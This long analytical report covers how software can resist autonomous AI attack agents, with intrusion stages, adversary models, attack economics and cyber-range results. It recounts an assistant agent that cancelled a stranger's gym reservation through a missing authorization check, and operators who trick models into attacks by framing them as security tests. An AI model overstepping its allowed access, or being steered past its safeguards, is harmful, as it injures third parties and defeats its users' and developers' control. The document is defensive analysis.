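# Defending deployed software against autonomous AI agents that lack moral restraint

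## Agents without restraint and the defences they meet

Every service on the internet faces attackers. For most of the internet's history these were people, or simple programs that repeated one trick against many targets. AI agents are newer, and can plan an intrusion, carry it out and change course when something blocks them, with little or no human direction. The large AI companies train their models to refuse such work and put filters around them, but whoever builds or runs the agent controls those measures. The owner of a website or company network cannot change them or check that they work. It is far from clear that today's ordinary software could withstand an agent whose safeguards are absent or have failed.

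An AI agent, as used here, is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model receives a goal and a description of the situation, picks an action (running a command, opening a web page, calling another program), receives the result, and picks again. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* describes the agents in one attack tool, CAIRN, similarly, saying that they observe an environment, assess what they find, decide on a next step and execute it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also stresses the loop in a report quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI as Cyberattacker*, which describes agents chaining tasks together with "only minimal, occasional human input". Nichols, Nevo and Greaves (2025), in *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem*, prefer a broader definition that covers any compound system of language models,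 memory and tools that works towards goals with some autonomy, because a narrow definition would soon go out of date. The loop matters most to defenders because it lets an agent read an unexpected error and try something else, where a script would usually stop.

Restraint is whatever makes an agent decline a harmful or unauthorised step that it could take, such as trained refusals, instructions or filters around the model. An agent is unrestrained if the defender cannot rely on its restraint, whatever the reason. This includes an agent that nearly always behaves well, because the defender cannot rely on it to do so every time.

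### How an intrusion proceeds

An agent breaks into a system in much the same way as a person does. Google's threat analysts wrote in their November 2026 findings that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same" and that the new challenge is speed and scale (Help Net Security, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human*, 2026).

The attacker first looks for machines that are reachable from the internet and have some weakness. SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* describes tools in which a planning agent divides this work among several others, which check a site for exposed files, flaws and internal interfaces. The AI can also choose the targets itself, as it did in a campaign discussed by the Regional Security Operations Center. The center's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* advises Texas universities and state agencies to assume that someone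 will try to exploit any serious flaw with public attack code within days.

The agent next tries to get in, usually with a stolen or guessed credential (a password, key or token that proves an identity to a system) or through a flaw for which the owner has not yet installed the fix. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) argues that defenders can no longer count on having "time to patch systems after vulnerabilities become known", which they have long taken for granted.

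The first foothold often gives the intruder little access, such as the account of a minor program that can read a few files. The intruder therefore tries to gain more privileges, ideally those of an administrator. The next step is lateral movement, which means using a foothold in one machine or account to reach others, typically with credentials found along the way. The intruder's final goal may be to copy data, encrypt it for ransom, or do anything else the task calls for. The agent that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 moved this way from a single data-processing machine to several internal server clusters, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

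Each step in such a chain gives the defender another chance to stop the attacker, but some harm takes only a single request.

### Three ways restraint goes missing

An operator can remove an agent's restraint or deceive the agent into setting it aside. AI-Radar's *AI Attacks* describes a campaign, documented by Anthropic, in which the operators split the attack into innocuous-looking tasks and convinced the model it was running legitimate security tests. The operator is not always a criminal. McKerchar explains in *When the "attacker" is an AI agent* that the models that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which had relaxed their safeguards to measure their full hacking ability.

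Restraint can also disappear when a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are public. Anyone with a copy can train the refusals away and run the result on private hardware, where no provider is watching. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) predicts that such models will circulate from person to person as ready-made hacking scripts once did. It argues that murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare because the long training that gives them their skill also instils an ethical code, and that a tool that supplies the ability without the training leaves the code out. This is an expert's argument, not a measurement, and its claim that small open models are already "just as good" as the leading commercial ones is stronger than it needs to be, since a lag between the two affects when the problem arrives more than whether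 it does. Attackers can also use both kinds of model. Help Net Security reports that the attack framework Google's analysts found on an exposed server connected to several frontier models and several locally run ones.

The remaining route requires no ill will. An agent given an innocent task treats other people's systems as means to complete it. In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported on a man who had asked his assistant, built with the open-source framework OpenClaw and running on Claude, to book him into a popular gym class. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the agent found that it could book further ahead than the gym allowed and, while testing what it could do, cancelled the reservation of the person at the head of a waitlist, which moved its user from fourth place to third. The agent could not undo the change when he told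 it to.

Accounts differ on how far the user caused this. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agent removed the stranger after the man asked to move up the list, and the security researcher Florian Roth argued that he had in effect requested the removal, since no legitimate feature could do what he wanted. The Next Web, however, cites ABC's reporting that the cancellation came before the request. The details deserve some caution because the story rests on the user's account and his agent's messages, and the booking company would not discuss it. ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, also relied on ABC's report when it linked the episode to "specification gaming", in which an agent technically achieves an objective through a loophole that conflicts with what the user meant.

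### What reaches the defender

A request to a web service carries a network address, usually a credential, the name of an operation and some data, but not the sender's reason for making it. A request to cancel a given reservation can be byte-for-byte identical whether it comes from a deceived model, an open model without refusals or an over-eager assistant.

Even after analysing more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion into its systems, Hugging Face could not tell whether the attacker was a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open model. The attacker was in fact another company's test agent, a possibility Hugging Face had not named.

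Agents leave some traces that can help to distinguish them from people and scripts. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked campaigns in which agents used standard tools but left distinct operational traces. Google's analysts think that current attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", though they expect the stealth to improve. The project behind *Hunting for AI hackers* set up honeypots, which are decoy servers, and looked for AI visitors by their timing and their reaction to planted text that a language model might obey. These signs don't show whether an agent lacks restraint, or why. A paying customer's well-behaved assistant is also an agent, so a service that blocked every agent would turn away legitimate business, and more of it each year if Axios is right that billions of agents could soon act on people's behalf.

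### Three controls on a booking site

Most deployed software relies on some mixture of access control, rate limits and monitoring, which engineers configured with a certain attacker in mind. Nichols and colleagues observe that judgements of which attacks are likely usually depend partly on cost and partly on "the practical constraints of humans, their patience, working hours and precision". The gym's booking site reflects these expectations.

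Access control is the set of rules and checks that decide which identity may do what to which resource. Logging in with a password establishes who a member is. The software should then check, for every operation, whether that member may perform it on that booking. According to the agent's own message, the gym's software made this check when anyone tried to make a reservation or join a waitlist for another member, and refused the request. It did not make the check for cancellations. This flaw is common enough to have an entry, *Missing Authorization*, in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses.

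A correctly implemented access check does not depend on the attacker's restraint, and it blocks the millionth attempt just as it blocked the first. Where a check is missing, the resource is protected only by the expectation that nobody will look. In a gym's app, for example, ordinary members press the buttons they are shown. Working through the operations behind those buttons used to take some skill and a free evening, which was a lot of effort for a gym class. A member who did find a gap also had reasons to leave it alone, from embarrassment to the risk of losing their membership. An AI agent makes the search easier and may give those reasons no weight. Access control also assumes that whoever presents a credential is its owner, which is why attackers so often use stolen credentials for lateral movement.

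A vast increase in the number of unskilled attackers matters for any defence that works by making success unlikely or resource-intensive. A reader commenting on the Schneier on Security essay argued that such an increase "doesn't actually matter", because a defence that bars one unskilled attacker bars them all. That seems right for a complete access check.

Rate limits are of this kind. A rate limit caps how many requests or attempts a service accepts in a period, counted per source, per account or in total. The standard for logins to US government services, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a concrete figure. The service must disable a login method after at most 100 consecutive failed attempts on one account. NIST explains the number as a compromise between the chance of a lucky guess and the trouble of restoring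 a locked account. A six-digit one-time code has a million possible values, so 100 guesses succeed about once in 10,000 tries:

$$\frac{100}{1{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

That is reassuring for a single member. But if an attacker already has the passwords of 10,000 members and uses every allowed attempt on each, the expected number of successes is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63%, even though no account exceeds its limit. The cap limits the risk to each account, but it is adequate for the whole service only if attackers find a million attempts too tedious or too expensive. A limit per network address likewise depends on the price of a new address, and SlashGear describes agents that change their address and try again when blocked.

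The cap also lets an attacker lock out a real member by using up the allowed attempts, and the member must then set up the login method again. NIST recognises this danger and permits extra measures against it, but an attacker who is indifferent to harm has no reason to avoid locking members out. A rate limit would not have prevented the cancelled reservation, which took only one request.

Monitoring means recording activity, flagging what looks suspicious and alerting whoever can act on it. The booking site would need a log of who cancelled whose reservation, a rule that flags a member cancelling someone else's, and a person or program with the authority to suspend the account. If nobody reads the log until Monday, weekend alarms won't reach anyone in time to act. After an intruder moved through its clusters over a weekend, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches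 a responder within minutes on any day.

Defenders thus expect attackers to move slowly enough for people to respond. Nichols and colleagues note that defenders have in many cases cut response times from weeks and months to minutes and hours, but they do not expect this to be enough against autonomous agents. They also worry that a very patient agent could spread its actions so thinly that none stands out from normal traffic.

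Monitoring also depends on fear of the consequences, more than the other two controls do. Much of a log's value comes from the ban, dismissal or prosecution it can lead to. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer quoted by The Next Web, said that "software is not a legal person" and so cannot be liable. He said liability might instead fall on the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model or even the operator of the vulnerable system, and that Australian law has not settled which. A criminal who directs an agent may still fear arrest. But in the gym case, if the cancellation did come before the request, no human had decided to cancel, so there was no decision that fear could have prevented. Cryptographers use separate formal models for attackers who avoid being caught and attackers who do not care, and much everyday monitoring is suited only to the first kind.

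### Four grades of resistance

"Resist" can mean several things, and a system may manage one while failing at another. Four grades cover most of what defenders want:

- Keep out: the attacker never gets to perform an action to which it has no right, however long it tries.
- Slow down: the attacker can succeed, but only after more time, attempts or money. The gain is worth something if the attacker gives up or the defender uses the time.
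- Detect and contain: the attacker gets in, and the defender notices and cuts it off before it reaches its goal, or at least before the damage spreads.
- Recover: the harm happens, and the defender restores the system and whatever the victims lost.

Security vendors have arrived at similar lists. In *When a frontier AI model breaks the law who is accountable*, for example, Forescout calls for environments in which unexpected actions can be "constrained, observed, stopped, and reversed".

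The booking site blocked the agent from two operations but did nothing to slow a third, cancelling a stranger's place on a waitlist. Nothing in the published story suggests that the company noticed. The warning came from the agent's user, who approved an email that the agent had drafted to the software provider. The agent could not put the stranger back because the site blocked it from joining a waitlist for someone else, and the stranger would have gone to the end of the queue by rejoining in person. An administrator with a log of the old order could presumably have repaired this in a minute, but no administrator can recall a stolen customer list once a copy is elsewhere. How far defenders can rely on recovery therefore depends on what could be lost.

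Better-behaved models would reduce the number of attacks, and work on them is worth doing for its own sake. After the gym story, the journalist Graham Barlow began telling his own agents to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. This is a sensible habit, but it restrains only his agents, and the booking company cannot write instructions for everyone else's. *Managing malevolent AI agents*, from ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, describes the alternative as ensuring that an agent which misbehaves "cannot cause material harm". By that standard, a system should be judged on which of the four grades it reaches against an agent whose restraint its defenders cannot verify, and on which of its controls would still work against an attacker that never tires, costs little to run and cannot be deterred by fear.

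## Theory: what adversary models and attack economics predict

Cryptographers must state exactly what an attacker can do before they can prove that a scheme is secure. Economists who study computer crime try to explain why most attacks a clever person could think of never happen. Much of this work predates AI agents, but both groups wrote down their assumptions, so we can see which protections depend on an attacker who cares about consequences or costs, and how quickly those protections weaken when the attacker doesn't.

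### Four kinds of adversary

The cryptographers' classification comes from secure multiparty computation, in which parties who distrust one another compute a joint result from private inputs. In a sealed-bid auction, for instance, the bidders want to learn who won without revealing the losing bids. The mildest adversary is semi-honest: it follows the agreed procedure but studies every message it receives for extra information. A malicious adversary may do anything within its computing power. In 2007 Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, argued that protection against semi-honest parties was too weak for many purposes, while very few protocols against malicious ones were efficient enough to use. They proposed a middle case, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. It was meant to describe companies, institutions and individuals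 for whom the embarrassment of being caught would be too damaging.

Their definition depends on a number between 0 and 1, the deterrence factor ε. Leaving out a negligible error term, it requires that

$$\Pr[\text{honest parties identify the cheat}] \geq \varepsilon \cdot \Pr[\text{cheating succeeds}]$$

and that the protocol almost never accuses an honest party.

Aumann and Lindell's two-party protocol achieves this with a spot check. One party prepares an encrypted version of the calculation for the other to run, and could substitute a different calculation that serves its own ends. To deter this, the protocol has the sender provide two copies. The recipient picks one at random, has the sender open it, inspects it, and runs the other. A sender who tampered with one copy has a one-in-two chance of being caught, so ε is 1/2. Using ten copies raises ε to 9/10. The most efficient variant of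 the two-copy protocol takes only about twice the work of a protocol designed for semi-honest parties.

Much everyday monitoring resembles this spot check and shares its main limitation, that cheating may succeed even when it is detected. Aumann and Lindell give three versions of their definition, and only the strictest ensures that a detected cheat learns nothing. Under the other two, the cheat may learn everyone's secrets while the victims learn only who took them, so an adversary that does not mind discovery can get what it wants on the first attempt. Even under the strictest version, with ε at 9/10, an adversary that could return under a new name after each failure would need only about ten attempts on average. The strictest version is equivalent to protection against a malicious adversary when ε is 1, and the definition guarantees nothing when ε is 0.

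*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) models an adversary that calculates its own gain. It divides the participants in a shared service with no central owner into Byzantine, altruistic and rational (BAR). Altruistic participants follow the rules even when doing so leaves them worse off. Rational ones break the rules if and only if they end up better off, after accounting for such things as the bandwidth they use and the threat of a fine. Byzantine participants may do anything for any reason. To test the model, Aiyer and colleagues built a backup service whose members store one another's files. If a member signs a promise to keep a file and later returns the wrong data, also signed, the two signatures prove the violation and the other members can punish it.

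That punishment works only if a trusted authority decides who may join, each member has a single cryptographic identity that is expensive to obtain and traceable to a real person, and fewer than a third of the members are Byzantine. Members who collude count as Byzantine even if their motives are ordinary. Few public websites come close to meeting these conditions. An operator may be able to run a thousand copies of one agent under a thousand accounts, all designed to collude.

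The models can be ranked from the mildest adversary to the worst. The last two columns of the table apply this ranking to ordinary software and go beyond the formal definitions.

| Adversary | What it does | What stops protecting the defender | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-honest | Follows the rules but studies whatever it receives | Trust that it will ignore sensitive data | Sending it no more data than it needs |
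| Covert | Breaks rules where detection is unlikely | Terms of use, hidden buttons | Spot checks and logs, even if someone reads them a week later |
| Rational | Breaks rules when the gain exceeds the cost, penalties included | Detection that leads to no serious penalty | Bans, fines, and costs high enough to spoil the profit |
| Malicious | Anything within its computing power | Penalties and costs as reasons to hold back | Checks that refuse the action, hard caps on attempts, and cutting the attacker off in time |

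The covert and rational adversary models overlap, since Aumann and Lindell also expect their covert adversary to weigh the risk of discovery against the benefit. In practice, a covert adversary already dislikes being discovered, while discovery deters a rational one only if the consequences leave it worse off.

A defender should plan for an unrestrained agent as if it were malicious, even though it may mean no harm. The assistant that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation was trying to help its user. Aiyer and colleagues' Byzantine category covers this case because it includes machines that are misprogrammed or "optimizing for an unknown utility function". Treating the agent as malicious means assuming only that it may do anything it is able to do, not that its abilities are unlimited. It still cannot guess a long random key or carry out an operation that a complete access check refuses.

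### Deterring the operator

An agent's operator may still fear punishment even if the agent does not. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) draws on the law of principals and agents to argue that users remain responsible for the foreseeable actions they delegate. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) discusses spreading responsibility more widely. Developers could have a duty to make their agents follow the law, deployers could be liable without proof of fault if the agents do not, and users could be obliged to avoid illegal agents. Punishing the agent itself looks less promising, because it is unclear what punishment would mean for something without a body, and a penalty on a whole model would also fall on instances that had done nothing wrong.

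If the operator is rational in Aiyer and colleagues' sense, a simple inequality shows what the law has to achieve. Suppose an attack costs $C$, succeeds with probability $s$ and then yields $G$, and exposes the operator with probability $q$ to a penalty worth $F$. The operator goes ahead when

$$sG > C + qF$$

The probability $q$ need not be high to deter an attack. If the operator values the penalty at $1 million, a 0.1% chance of punishment per attack cancels an expected profit of $1,000. The law is therefore a serious deterrent for anyone within its reach. Running thousands of attacks also gives investigators more evidence.

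But $q$ may be close to zero. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that the owner of a probed service has a record of the requests but no direct way to connect them to the responsible operator. Covert security in cryptography has a similar problem. *Calling Out Cheaters* explains that, under the basic model, a party that detects cheating cannot prove it to a judge. The paper proposes a protocol that gives the victim a certificate to publish, which a malicious party cannot forge to frame someone innocent. The paper argues that fear of public humiliation or legal action would then make even a small deterrence factor sufficient. Ordinary web requests carry no such certificate, and an attacker may have stolen both the credential and the machine that sent them.

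The objection is therefore right about some operators. A known company with a reputation to protect, such as OpenAI after its test agents broke into Hugging Face, has strong reasons to contain its next test. The law is much less likely to deter an anonymous criminal running an open model on private hardware in another country, or to prevent harm that no person chose. Deterrence can usefully reduce the number of attackers a service faces, but the service's owner can't rely on it once an attack is under way.

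### When an attack pays

Plenty of people use weak passwords for years and come to no harm. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, has spent much of his career explaining why. An attacker who wants money, according to Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, goes ahead only if the expected gain exceeds the cost:

$$E[G] - C > 0$$

The gain is an average over all attempts, including failures. The cost includes finding suitable victims and turning access into money. Herley calls it "the principal brake on attacker effort". He also points out that two billion internet users would outnumber even two million attackers a thousand to one, so most users could never receive much individual attention.

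How an attack's cost grows with the number of victims matters as much as the cost itself. According to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, sending ten million phishing emails costs hardly more than sending five million once the infrastructure exists. If an attack needs work on each victim, doubling the number of victims doubles the cost. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley argued that such work pays only against people worth much more than average, who are rare. By his figures, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth.

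Finding the victims worth attacking is itself expensive. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, he has to find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among good targets as among bad ones. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of dogs' names. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

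Many weak systems survived because their defences went untested, as the skilled hours needed to attack them were worth more elsewhere. A long record without incidents is therefore poor evidence that a system would withstand an attacker whose time costs little.

An invented case shows how sharply this can change. Suppose a tailored intrusion into a small firm has a 5% chance of yielding $20,000. The expected gain is

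$$0.05 \times \$20{,}000 = \$1{,}000$$

If an attack on a firm brings in $1,000 on average but takes $5,000 worth of a specialist's time, the attacker loses $4,000 on average and leaves the firm alone. If an agent can make the same attempt for $50, the attacker makes an average profit of $950, even though the firm's defences are as good as before.

*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) states the same condition from the defender's side. Attacking stops paying when the probability of blocking an attack exceeds

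$$1 - \frac{\text{cost of the attack}}{\text{benefit of success}}$$

In the hypothetical case, the firm has to block more than 75% of attacks to deter the specialist, but more than 99.75% to make the $50 attack unprofitable. It blocks 95%, which is more than enough to deter the specialist but far too little to make the $50 attack unprofitable.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a hypothetical ten-person ransomware group that attempts 200 attacks a year, succeeds in 6.4% of them and collects $165,000 from each success. That comes to about $10,560 per attempt and $2.1 million a year before costs, which is modest by the standards of organised crime. The paper checks these estimates against plausible salaries. It also estimates the harm from a successful attack at $0.8 million, about five times the ransom, so a victim can sensibly spend more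 on preventing an attack than the attacker stands to make from it.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues applied this reasoning to language models in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025). They value an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building an exploit. An application with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with ten million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so attackers concentrated on popular software. Attackers also had to treat all victims alike, typically by encrypting everyone's files and demanding a ransom, because they lacked the time to find out what each victim would pay most to protect. Carlini and colleagues argue that models can lower the cost of finding simple flaws in obscure software and read through what each victim has stored. An attacker could then target many victims and tailor the attack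 to each one, which had almost never been possible.

Carlini and colleagues tested the reading part on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were genuine. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% genuine. The conventional scan cost about $1.50, while the cheapest models cost $60 to $100, so using a model was worthwhile only if a password was worth more than about 40 cents. They expected falling prices to make language models the better choice. By their comparison, a small model of the time was more precise than GPT-4 had been at its launch, at a hundredth of the price.

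These economics hold even when the model makes mistakes. If one attempt in ten fails because the model reported a flaw that does not exist, the attacker loses about a tenth of the revenue. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) agree in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, and attribute the old balance to a shortage of skilled labour that agents now relieve. Neither work demonstrates a complete, profitable campaign, since Carlini and colleagues tested separate steps and Zhuo and colleagues wrote a position paper.

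Some evidence suggests that criminals have been slow to respond. net.wars' *The Sutton effect*, a report from an academic workshop on the economics of security, describes work by Ben Collier, Jack Hughes and Daniel Thomas, who found that AI-assisted coding has changed the cybercrime business little so far. The report adds that the lower levels of the trade were already heavily automated. Defenders can infer from a fall in the cost of attacking that the pressure on them will grow, but not how soon criminals will reorganise to take advantage of it.

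Herley's observation that access is not the same as money still applies. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers once they discover them, so a thief needs accomplices who receive the money and send it on by a route that no bank can reverse. The supply of accomplices limits the business more than the supply of stolen passwords does, and an agent that steals passwords faster doesn't remove this bottleneck. But the bottleneck doesn't protect against an attacker who wants the data itself or wants to cause disruption. It also wouldn't have helped the stranger on the waitlist, whose place had no resale value. Herley accepts that his argument would fail if attacks cost nothing, since defenders would again have to block every one. Agents cost money to run, but their operators may not notice the cost of another hundred attempts.

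Could defenders restore the old balance by working faster? *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) examines a game in which the defender invests first and the attacker then chooses how hard to search for flaws. The attacker's best choice is to make no effort at all once

$$m\mu \geq \theta, \qquad \theta = \frac{vr}{c_A}$$

where $m$ is the rate at which the defender discovers flaws, $\mu$ the rate of repair, $v$ the value of the target to the attacker, $r$ the productivity of the attacker's search and $c_A$ the attack cost. If the attacker does search, the chance of a compromise is $1-\sqrt{m\mu/\theta}$.

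Suppose a defender only just meets this condition for deterrence, and the cost of an attack then falls by a factor of 100. The defender could deter the attacker again by finding flaws ten times faster and repairing them ten times faster. If the defender changes nothing, the chance of a compromise rises from zero to 90%. The exact figure depends on the model's assumptions, including that the attacker weighs costs, but it illustrates how abruptly a defence that relies on cost can fail.

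### The arithmetic of persistence

Cheap attempts also allow an attacker to try the same target many more times. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

A person might well give up after five attempts, which give a 0.5% chance of at least one success when $p$ is 0.1%. With 5,000 attempts, the chance is 99.3%.

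Monitoring improves these odds a great deal if it works instantly. Let each attempt set off an alarm with probability $d$, and suppose the first alarm ends the attack. An attempt that neither succeeds nor raises an alarm leaves both sides where they were, so it can be ignored. The chance that a given attempt does one or the other (or both) is $1-(1-p)(1-d)$, which equals $p+d-pd$. A persistent attacker therefore succeeds with probability

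$$\frac{p}{p+d-pd}$$

counting an attempt that succeeds and raises an alarm at the same moment as a win for the attacker. With $p$ at 0.1% and $d$ at 1%, this is about 9%. A detector that misses 99 attempts in 100 has turned near-certain defeat into fairly good odds.

But an alarm does not stop anything until somebody or something acts on it. The response lag is the time, or the number of attacker actions, between the first alarm and effective containment. If the attacker makes $R$ further attempts in that interval, the defender wins only if the alarm comes before any success and all $R$ attempts then fail. The attacker's chance becomes

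$$1-\frac{d(1-p)}{p+d-pd}\,(1-p)^R$$

The next table keeps $p$ at 0.1% and compares the weak detector with a perfect one that raises an alarm on the first attempt.

| Further attempts after the first alarm | Attacker's chance, 1% detection per attempt | Attacker's chance, perfect detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 18% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.4% | 99.3% |

At a lag of 1,000 attempts, replacing the weak detector with a perfect one barely helps. Keeping the weak detector but cutting the lag to 100 attempts reduces the attacker's chance of success from 67% to 18%. A company in this position would do better to spend on faster response than on more sensitive alarms.

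Measuring a lag in minutes can obscure how many more attempts an attacker makes before anyone responds. In 17 minutes, a person who needs ten minutes per attempt makes one or two more, while an agent that makes one attempt a second makes about 1,000. A rate limit of six attempts a minute would cut the agent's total to about 100, provided it applies to everything the attacker sends combined and not just to each address or account. The rate limit need not stop the attack by itself, because it gives the responder time to act.

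Adding defences is another option. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, supposes that an attack has to pass $n$ independent layers, each of which fails with probability $f$. The chance that at least one of $N$ attacks gets through is

$$1-(1-f^n)^N$$

Ten layers that each fail 43% of the time keep this risk to about 0.1% against five attacks. By the same formula, about 25 such layers would keep the risk that low against a million attacks. Each extra layer multiplies the number of attacks needed, so a moderate number of additional layers can offset a very large increase in attacks.

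Lohn also considers attackers that learn. A layer they have broken stays broken for them, so they can work through the layers one at a time until the defender detects them. In his example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers, and each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking the current layer and a 5% chance of being detected. Lohn puts the risk of even one undetected breach below 5%. That estimate is much too low because his formula uses the average number of attempts needed to break the layers, while most breaches come from the few attackers who get lucky and finish early.

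The exact formula above gives an attacker a 51% chance of passing one layer before an alarm, and about one chance in 22,000 of passing all 15. With 100,000 attackers, the chance that at least one gets through is about 99%. Reducing that risk to below 5% takes 22 layers, even with no response lag. Lohn's broader conclusion still holds, since seven more layers are enough, but a system designed with only 15 would be badly exposed.

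His treatment of speed is more reassuring. If AI speeds up attackers and defenders by the same factor, each attack is as likely to succeed as before, although more attacks fit into a month. Some steps can't speed up much. A hard drive encrypts at the same rate whether a person or an AI gave the command, and a phishing attack can't proceed until someone opens the email. Defenders can also slow things down on purpose, for example by requiring human approval for risky actions or throttling large transfers.

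### What the independence assumption hides

All of these calculations assume that attempts are independent. Lohn notes that attempts by today's worms and botnets typically all fail or all succeed against a given target, because they repeat one technique. Five thousand repetitions of a failed technique therefore count as a single attempt. AI agents might vary their approach enough to make their attempts independent.

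A success rate of 0.1% can also mean that one service in 1,000 has a gap that any attacker will find and the other 999 have none. A single attempt on a randomly chosen service then has a 0.1% chance of success, and repeating it 5,000 times on the same service doesn't raise that chance. If the attacker instead tries 5,000 different services once each, the chance of at least one success is about 99.3%. Persistence against a sound service gains the attacker nothing in this case, and an agent that can't get in may move on to another target.

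In practice $p$ changes during an attack. An agent may learn from an error message and improve its next attempt, while a defender who notices an attempt may repair the flaw, which also stops other attackers from using it. Lohn's model omits the effect on other attackers, so it somewhat understates defenders' chances.

The chance of detection also varies between attackers. The 9% result assumed that every attempt had the same 1% chance of raising an alarm. If half the attackers use stolen credentials and never look suspicious, while the other half raise alarms on 2% of attempts, the average is still 1%. But the attackers with stolen credentials all succeed eventually, which raises the overall success rate to about 52%. A monitoring team that tests its alarms only with noisy attacks could easily miss this problem.

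Layers of defence often share a weakness, such as an administrator's credential that can disable several of them. Ten independent layers that each fail 43% of the time let through about one attack in 4,600. If one attack in 100 obtains a credential that disables all ten, the chance that an attack succeeds is at least 1%, nearly fifty times as high. Adding an eleventh layer under the same administrator's control would not reduce that 1%.

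## Experiments in test networks: how far agents get and what defences change

The formulas above depend on the chance that an attempt succeeds and the chance that it raises an alarm. Researchers can measure the chance of success fairly well in a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for testing attack and defence. Few public experiments have measured how often attempts raise alarms, and even fewer have had anyone respond to the alarms.

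### Networks that nobody guards

Many of the best-documented results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its test network The Last Ones has about 20 machines on four subnetworks. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't show whether outer defences would have stopped it.

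AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). It also finished 3 of 10 runs of Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system that the April version had never completed. By the summer the best score on The Last Ones was 7 in 10, according to a joint assessment by AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026).

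Ten runs are a small sample, so three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45%, the newer one would still succeed at least three more times than the older one in about one comparison out of eight. The improvement is nonetheless easy to believe, because the newer version also completed a range that the older one had failed.

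AISI also estimates the longest cyber tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months. AISI later found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had exceeded even that trend, though it could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

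The Last Ones range has no active defenders or defensive tooling, and an agent is not penalised for actions that would trigger an alert. A failed run also leaves no locked accounts or suspicious administrators to hinder the next one. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had network access. Many organisations fit that description, but the result gives little idea of how the same agent would do against a network with working alarms.

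### A hardened network with no planted route

On 1 December 2026, AISI published a much harder test called Zero Energy, which simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the test has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes those controls. The corporate, management and research systems have separate sets of accounts. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, the systems sign or encrypt internal traffic, and endpoint protection (software that looks for malicious behaviour on individual machines) runs automatically. The agents began with a network connection but no credentials for the company's accounts, and had to obtain the scrambled password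 of the research network's chief administrator.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the public versions' safeguards. Given its 12 successes in 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions is very likely above 78%. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

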